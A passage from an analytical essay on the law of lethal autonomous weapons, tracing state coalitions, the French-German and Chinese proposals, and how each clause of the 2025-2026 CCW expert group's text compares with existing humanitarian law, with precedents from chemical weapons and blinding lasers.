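The human rights argument starts from the fact that IHL governs only armed conflict. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would also threaten rights that matter in peacetime, including the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and a remedy. Richard Moyes (2019) of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, objected to the GGE's habit of affirming that IHL applies to LAWS. He thought this "adds nothing", because everyone can take it for granted, and helps to keep human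 rights law out of the discussion. A CCW protocol might not fully solve the problem, since the convention is also about armed conflict, but a ban on making or transferring the weapons could still keep them from the police.

Dignity is the hardest of these arguments to test. As the ICRC explains it, a person who decides to kill can recognise the target as human and can choose restraint even when the law permits force, whereas a sensor reduces the target to data. But a gunner firing at map coordinates may never see the people who die, and IHL permits that. The proposed ban would also let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside. The ICRC answers that the ethical concern covers every autonomous weapon that endangers people and is most acute when the weapon targets them directly. Anyone who accepts this has a reason for a ban that would remain even if the software improved. It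 is a reason to change the law, because IHL has no general rule that a human must choose each person killed.

Both campaign groups want a treaty because guidance would not bind anyone. The ICRC adds that, without firm rules, armies' own practice could gradually weaken existing protections for people. The legal certainty of a treaty would be most useful among states that join and mean to comply, and less useful against Russia or the United States if they stayed out.

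### The coalition for a treaty

Latin American and Caribbean states were the first large regional bloc to back the campaign. In February 2023 more than 30 of them met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Caribbean states issued their own declaration that September, and West African states followed with a communiqué from Freetown in 2024.

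In 2023, fourteen states, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, also turned the idea into a draft protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to Mako, it would have prohibited lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, covered unpredictable systems, and added explicit measures on accountability. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts did not adopt it.

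Support then moved from the general idea of a treaty to the GGE's own text. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) for 39 parties, which said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, puts the total at 46 states at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group of parties also stressed its support for a binding instrument. Four more joined in September, bringing the total to 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW.

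The same monitors count 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general. The two figures measure different things, because some of the 76 have not explicitly said that the instrument they are ready to negotiate should be binding. Opinion was also more evenly divided among the 26 countries most active in discussion at the March session, of which 13 supported a legal instrument, 8 did not and 5 had declared no position.

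At a September forum in New York co-sponsored by six governments, ministers called for negotiations to begin in November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

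A majority of CCW parties could start negotiations another way. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties, so the 70 already willing to negotiate would be enough if nearly all of them agreed to this route. However, Article 8 also says that the conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus. A single state may therefore still be able to block the protocol's adoption.

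### The French and German version

France and Germany came to the two-tier approach from a more cautious position. Germany had earlier joined France in seeking a political declaration instead of a full ban, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*. The German research institute SWP (2022) observed that Germany still had no national position beyond a coalition pledge to outlaw lethal systems "completely beyond the control of humans".

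That year the two countries and five other European states put the pledge into a CCW proposal. In their *Working paper* (2022), Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". States would regulate other systems through legal review, testing, limits on the mission, and human control throughout the weapon's life.

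The seven states described weapons that cannot comply with IHL as already "de facto prohibited", and inferred that systems wholly outside human control are unlawful too. They did not present the ban as new law on use. They claimed it would have practical value because states would commit themselves not to develop, produce or acquire such weapons, and would carry out that commitment at national level.

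Taken alone, the ban would probably affect few weapons. Commanders want weapons that follow orders, so few armies would knowingly buy one that operates outside a chain of command. A drone that picks its own targets for six hours within an area set by an officer is arguably still within such a chain. Most of the proposal's practical effect would come from its second tier, which would also address more of the accountability problem than the ban would. That tier includes reviewing strikes afterwards where feasible, investigating credible allegations and prosecuting those suspected of grave breaches.

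In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, France still defended the two tiers, distinguishing "fully" from "partially" autonomous systems (France, 2024). That year it also told the other parties that it preferred the CCW because it considered it the only forum able to produce measures that the likely developers of LAWS would accept. Both countries joined Brazil's statement in 2025 and its successor in August 2026, so they now accept the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations. Those statements refer to "an instrument" and do not say that it must be binding.

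### China's five characteristics

China also proposes to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it gave "unacceptable" systems five basic characteristics:

- The system carries enough lethal force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
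- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In the paragraph after its list of characteristics, China suggested a legal instrument, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, for systems with "all of the five characteristics". A weapon with only four of them would fall outside that ban, although China introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", which might suggest that it was open to a wider one.

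It is hard to name a real weapon with all five features. A buried landmine comes fairly close, since it is lethal, acts without supervision and explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, but it does not learn. A loitering munition may choose its own target, but its makers design it to look for particular things, such as radars. Even a drone that learned during its mission would fall outside the ban if its operator could call it back. A military would also have little use for a machine it could not aim or stop.

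The fourth characteristic makes the list redundant as a rule on use, because existing law already forbids using a weapon that kills regardless of its target, whether or not it can learn. China's ban could add restrictions on development or production, but the class of weapons it covers is probably empty.

China defined "acceptable" systems quite strictly, as those that are always under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Many weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's definitions. A missile that finds its own target and cannot be recalled is not acceptable, but it is unacceptable only if it also kills indiscriminately and evolves. Mako thinks the definitions are permissive in practice, leaving room for many systems that China is developing. China proposed that states regulate acceptable systems, but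 it would let each state choose its own measures. In October 2025 it told the General Assembly's First Committee that it would support negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on what a LAWS is and what the rules should cover.

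## What each clause of the negotiated text adds to existing law

Most clauses in the negotiated text have a counterpart in existing law. The clearest exceptions were a ban on making and transferring unlawful systems and a limit on what autonomous weapons may attack, but both were dropped during drafting.

The paragraph numbers changed as the Group's Chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the text between November 2024 and September 2026. The paragraph on legal review was number 39 on 2 September 2026, 38 the next day and 37 the day after. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, which uses Roman numerals, predates most of the cuts. UNODA (2026) lists a rolling text of 5 June, which became the core of the draft report of 7 July.

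| Clause | Existing rule behind it | What it would add | Course of the drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of systems incapable of lawful use (December, III.1) | Articles 35(2) and 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, and custom | Nothing on use | Already in the Group's 2023 conclusions, and kept |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited (December, III.2) | Articles 51(4) and 57 | Clearer wording | Still in the July draft; not among the main changes announced on 3 September |
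| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transfer (December, III.4) | No general rule | Duties before use | Deleted on 3 September |
| Human judgement and control (December, III.6 and 7) | Articles 48, 51 and 57 | Practical guidance without thresholds | Became "control and human judgement" |
| Use against military objects only (December, III.7E) | Article 52(2) | A stricter limit on targets, on the ICRC's reading | Gone by July |
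| Legal review (December, IV.1 and 2) | Article 36 | Review of modified systems | "Should" became "must", tied to each state's own obligations |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems (July, paragraph 39(c)) | Partly implicit in Articles 51 and 57 | Mainly traceability | Dropped from the final text |
| No targeting of people | None | A new prohibition | Absent from the December and July drafts and from the final text |

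### Two bans on use

Paragraph III.1 of the December draft prohibits the use of LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". A state that used such a weapon would break existing law whether or not it had accepted the clause. The clause leaves open whether one imaginable lawful use is enough to exempt a weapon from the prohibition. It does not refer to the weapon's normal or expected use, which would have largely settled the question.

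Even so, the United States asked on 2 September to replace "which are" with "if they are", as in the Group's earlier reports, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The difference is small, but a ban on LAWS "which are" indiscriminate might suggest that such systems exist, while "if" leaves the question open.

Paragraph III.2 prohibits using LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The ban depends on the particular attack, so it can apply to a weapon that has lawful uses elsewhere. Article 51(4) already covers effects that an attacker cannot limit. It does not mention anticipating them, but nobody can weigh expected civilian harm without some idea of what the weapon will do. The clause makes that step explicit, which might help a legal adviser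 explain to a commander why a launch would be unlawful. It sets no new standard, because the words "as required by IHL" refer back to the general rules.

The United States called this paragraph "unclear and duplicative" and opposed creating "a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions". A paragraph can be both unclear and duplicative, because two rules that cover the same conduct in different words can lead to arguments about the difference. The ICRC listed this paragraph among those states had to keep, because it puts the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practical terms.

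### The deleted ban on making and transferring

Under paragraph III.4 of the December draft, states were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep, acquire or transfer the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these afterwards. The exception did not mention manufacture, so a state that wanted such a weapon to practise against would have had to use one made before the rule applied or one made in breach of it.

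Australia could accept the clause, by then numbered paragraph 34, if later negotiators worked out how it would operate, including the exceptions for countermeasures. Türkiye wanted it deleted. On 2 September it objected that "shall" created a free-standing obligation with consequences for procurement and industrial policy. It argued that IHL governs the use of weapons and does not generally ban making, stockpiling or transferring them, except under treaties negotiated for that purpose, such as those on chemical weapons, biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

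Türkiye meant this as a reason to reject the clause, but it is also the best evidence that the clause would have added something to existing law. Some existing rules restrict transfers. The Arms Trade Treaty, for example, forbids its parties from exporting arms that they know will be used in attacks on civilians. But the United States, Russia and several other large exporters are not parties to it, and no general rule forbids a state from building a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

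Ukraine asked whether this paragraph matched the "never under any circumstances" formula. That formula, used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, allows no exception for retaliation or for an enemy outside the treaty. The exceptions in the December draft suggest that the drafters meant something weaker, but "refrain from" doesn't show how much weaker. According to United Nations records, Japan supported the clause's general purpose that same afternoon but asked for more discussion and a different verb.

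In den Bosch removed the paragraph the next morning. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He added that the clause might return in negotiations on a possible instrument.

His second reason applies better to transfers than to manufacture. If no general duty forbids states to manufacture these weapons, recommending that they refrain could hardly weaken one. The text uses "must" elsewhere for existing obligations, so using it here would have implied that such a duty existed, which Türkiye had just denied. In den Bosch had a day and a half left to reach consensus, and probably no verb would have satisfied everyone.

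Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, but none withdrew its support for the text. Brazil expected future work to resolve the issue. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address responsible transfers or the risk of diversion.

The revised draft did keep a general paragraph, based on III.8 of the December text, about taking the agreed elements into account in design and development as well as use. In December the wording was that states "must" do this, but by the last session "must" had become "should". The United States complained that it was unclear what states were being asked to do. The criticism is fair, and the paragraph was a poor substitute for a ban on manufacture.

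### Control, time and area

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS are lawful. IHL does not use this phrase, but nobody can follow its rules on attacks without some control over a weapon's effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the Group on 1 September that IHL requires control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC did not regard this as a new standard.

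In den Bosch had suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed this, because the old order could suggest that people must control the system throughout its operation. Norway was very sceptical, and regarded the old wording as already a major concession. Pakistan worried that "control", without "human" in front of it, might be read as something a machine could exercise over itself, but the new order stayed in the text.

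Delegates also disagreed about what people must be able to do after launch. The Chair suggested that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. Norway and Pakistan feared that a single determination before launch would satisfy this wording. Norway pointed out that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Israel, by contrast, worried that the sentence might require a human determination for each use, which in its view IHL does not.

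Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, as requiring that people be able to apply a judgement at the moment the law requires one. On Singapore's reading, Ireland's wording would have gone well beyond existing law, which requires an attacker to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful but does not require every weapon to be recallable. Norway's reading would have added much less.

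The December draft also lists measures that states "should" take, including limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The list is useful as a checklist but gives no figures, and the ICRC noted that the text sets no maximum area or time. By September the relevant measures required only that a user *can* impose the limits. Canada and Israel did not regard the listed measures as obligations, while Pakistan objected to treating them as options to choose from.

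The Chair's suggestions also dropped the reference to the number of engagements, which he treated as part of the "scale" of an operation. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted it restored. Norway argued that a system is more likely to keep behaving as the commander intended if it must get fresh authorisation after a certain number of strikes.

The measure on machine learning is more specific. Under the December text, states were to ensure that a system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. IHL has no express rule on this, although a weapon that changed its own targeting might well violate IHL's general rules. Israel wanted to bar only changes that would violate IHL, since software may adapt harmlessly within limits people have set. In a closing statement on 4 September, recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye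 took the surviving clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised.

### The missing limits on targets

Paragraph III.7E of the December draft would have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and restricted their use to "military objects". The ICRC reads this as limiting use to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and cites a similar provision in the May 2025 draft. That reading is plausible, but Additional Protocol I defines "military objectives", not "military objects". A government could therefore have argued that a house was also a military object while soldiers occupied it. On that view, the clause would have added little to existing law, at least for buildings and vehicles.

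The limit had disappeared by the draft of 7 July 2026, and the ICRC failed to get it restored. The text also lacks the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wanted because of the risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. On 2 September, Stop Killer Robots asked for the same ban, arguing that software may reproduce sexism, racism and ableism when it selects human targets. The December draft only asks states to take measures against unintended bias. A system with a target profile that represents human beings could therefore satisfy every clause of the text, as long as its use complied with IHL.

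### Legal review and predictability

In the December draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations". By 2 September they "must" do so, but in accordance with their obligations under international law. The change probably weakened the clause for states outside Additional Protocol I, even though "must" sounds stronger. The December wording recommended reviews to every state, whereas a state with no duty to review can satisfy the later wording by doing nothing. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, defended the new wording as an accurate description of the law, since most states are directly obliged to conduct reviews.

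The separate provision on modified systems is more useful. Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, and it can be hard to say when a software update makes an old weapon new. The December draft calls for another review when a change significantly affects how a system finds, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Russia thought legal review, as ordinarily understood, already covered this. The United States proposed a narrower test, under which states should review a change that could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which they may use it. Either test would give reviewers more guidance than the word "new".

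The December draft refers to anticipating effects but does not use the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable", although the July draft included all four ideas. Pakistan explained most clearly why they belonged there. It argued that people can judge an attack beforehand only if they can predict what the system will do and rely on it to behave consistently, and that investigators can establish who was responsible afterwards only if they can trace and explain what it did.

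Russia told the same meeting that it did not understand what these concepts meant or how they would work in practice. Türkiye objected more narrowly that the Chair had removed "adequately" and so seemed to demand a guarantee that no complex system could give. Utrecht University argued that predictability is already implicit in the rules on precautions and proportionality. If the paragraph was not adopted, it suggested recommending that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a system had functioned.

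That suggestion shows where the clause could have added most to existing law. IHL presupposes that attackers can foresee a weapon's effects, but has no express rule that a weapon must record its decisions. In den Bosch kept the paragraph on 3 September with further clarifications, but the last round of edits removed it. According to the UN record of his summary to the Preparatory Committee, the remaining text required that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood".

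### A bus that briefly carried troops

The ICRC mentions a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander launches a loitering munition at 09:00 to search 50 square kilometres for four hours and attack any bus it finds. The only bus in the area is carrying 30 soldiers. They get off at 09:30, and the bus returns to its normal route. At 11:00 the munition finds it and kills 25 villagers.

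The munition selects its target from a class of vehicles, so it is a LAWS. In den Bosch explained on 4 September that it may not be one if personnel themselves have selected a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

Under existing law, the bus was a military objective at 09:00 because of its use, and a civilian object at 11:00. Whether the launch was lawful depends mostly on what the commander knew or should have found out. If the commander knew that the soldiers would be aboard for only half an hour of the four hours, and the munition was equally likely to find the bus at any moment, the chance of finding it with the soldiers aboard was one in eight. That launch would almost certainly be unlawful. If the commander had reliable intelligence that the army would keep the bus all day, the launch might be lawful, although the same villagers would die.

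The December draft leads to much the same answers, because its ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit depends on what IHL requires. It would also prompt the commander to think about duration. A 20-minute search would have ended before the soldiers got off, but the draft leaves the length of the search to the commander. It would not require a radio link to recall the munition, because self-destruction is one of the alternatives it permits. The result changes only if "military objects" means objects that are military by nature. In that case, states should not use the munition against a bus at all, even with the soldiers aboard. The September text lacks that limit, so the answer under that text again depends on the general rules.

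The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military objectives by nature would rule out the attack whatever the commander knew. Its proposed ban on targeting people would not apply, even with people inside the bus, because the target profile represents a bus. For half an hour, the restriction on objects would require the commander either to forgo a strike that existing law might allow or to use a weapon whose target a person selects. But nobody would have to guess how long a bus will stay in military use.

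### Gas and blinding lasers

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their manufacture. Many states also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States and the Soviet Union each later built stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed both gaps for chemical weapons by forbidding its parties to develop, produce, keep, transfer or use them, even in retaliation. It also requires parties to destroy their stocks under inspection. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed by all parties to more than 70,000 tonnes.

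This is strong evidence that a ban on making a weapon can add a great deal to a ban on using it. The comparison is much weaker for the paragraph that in den Bosch deleted. Inspectors can identify a nerve agent and count the shells that contain it, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone has any lawful use, and an engineer may be able to change whether it does with a software update. The deleted paragraph also did not provide for inspectors, declarations or a timetable for destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all of these, yet Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

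The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is closer to the present case. It belongs to the same convention, states adopted it by consensus, and the earlier law was disputed. It bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and requires feasible precautions against blinding people with other lasers. That is a small two-tier system, and the ban on transfers shows that a CCW protocol can restrict more than use. The protocol also appears to have worked without a ban on manufacture, since no army is known to have adopted such lasers on a large scale.

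Armies had little to lose from the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they had other ways of disabling soldiers and kept the lasers they used for range-finding and guidance. Several now regard autonomous targeting as a major advantage, so they have more reason to resist a ban or to read it narrowly. The laser protocol also settled the dispute over blinding lasers by naming a kind of weapon, but the ban on LAWS incapable of lawful use does not name one. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would follow the precedent more closely, because designers usually know whether they have built a weapon to recognise a person.
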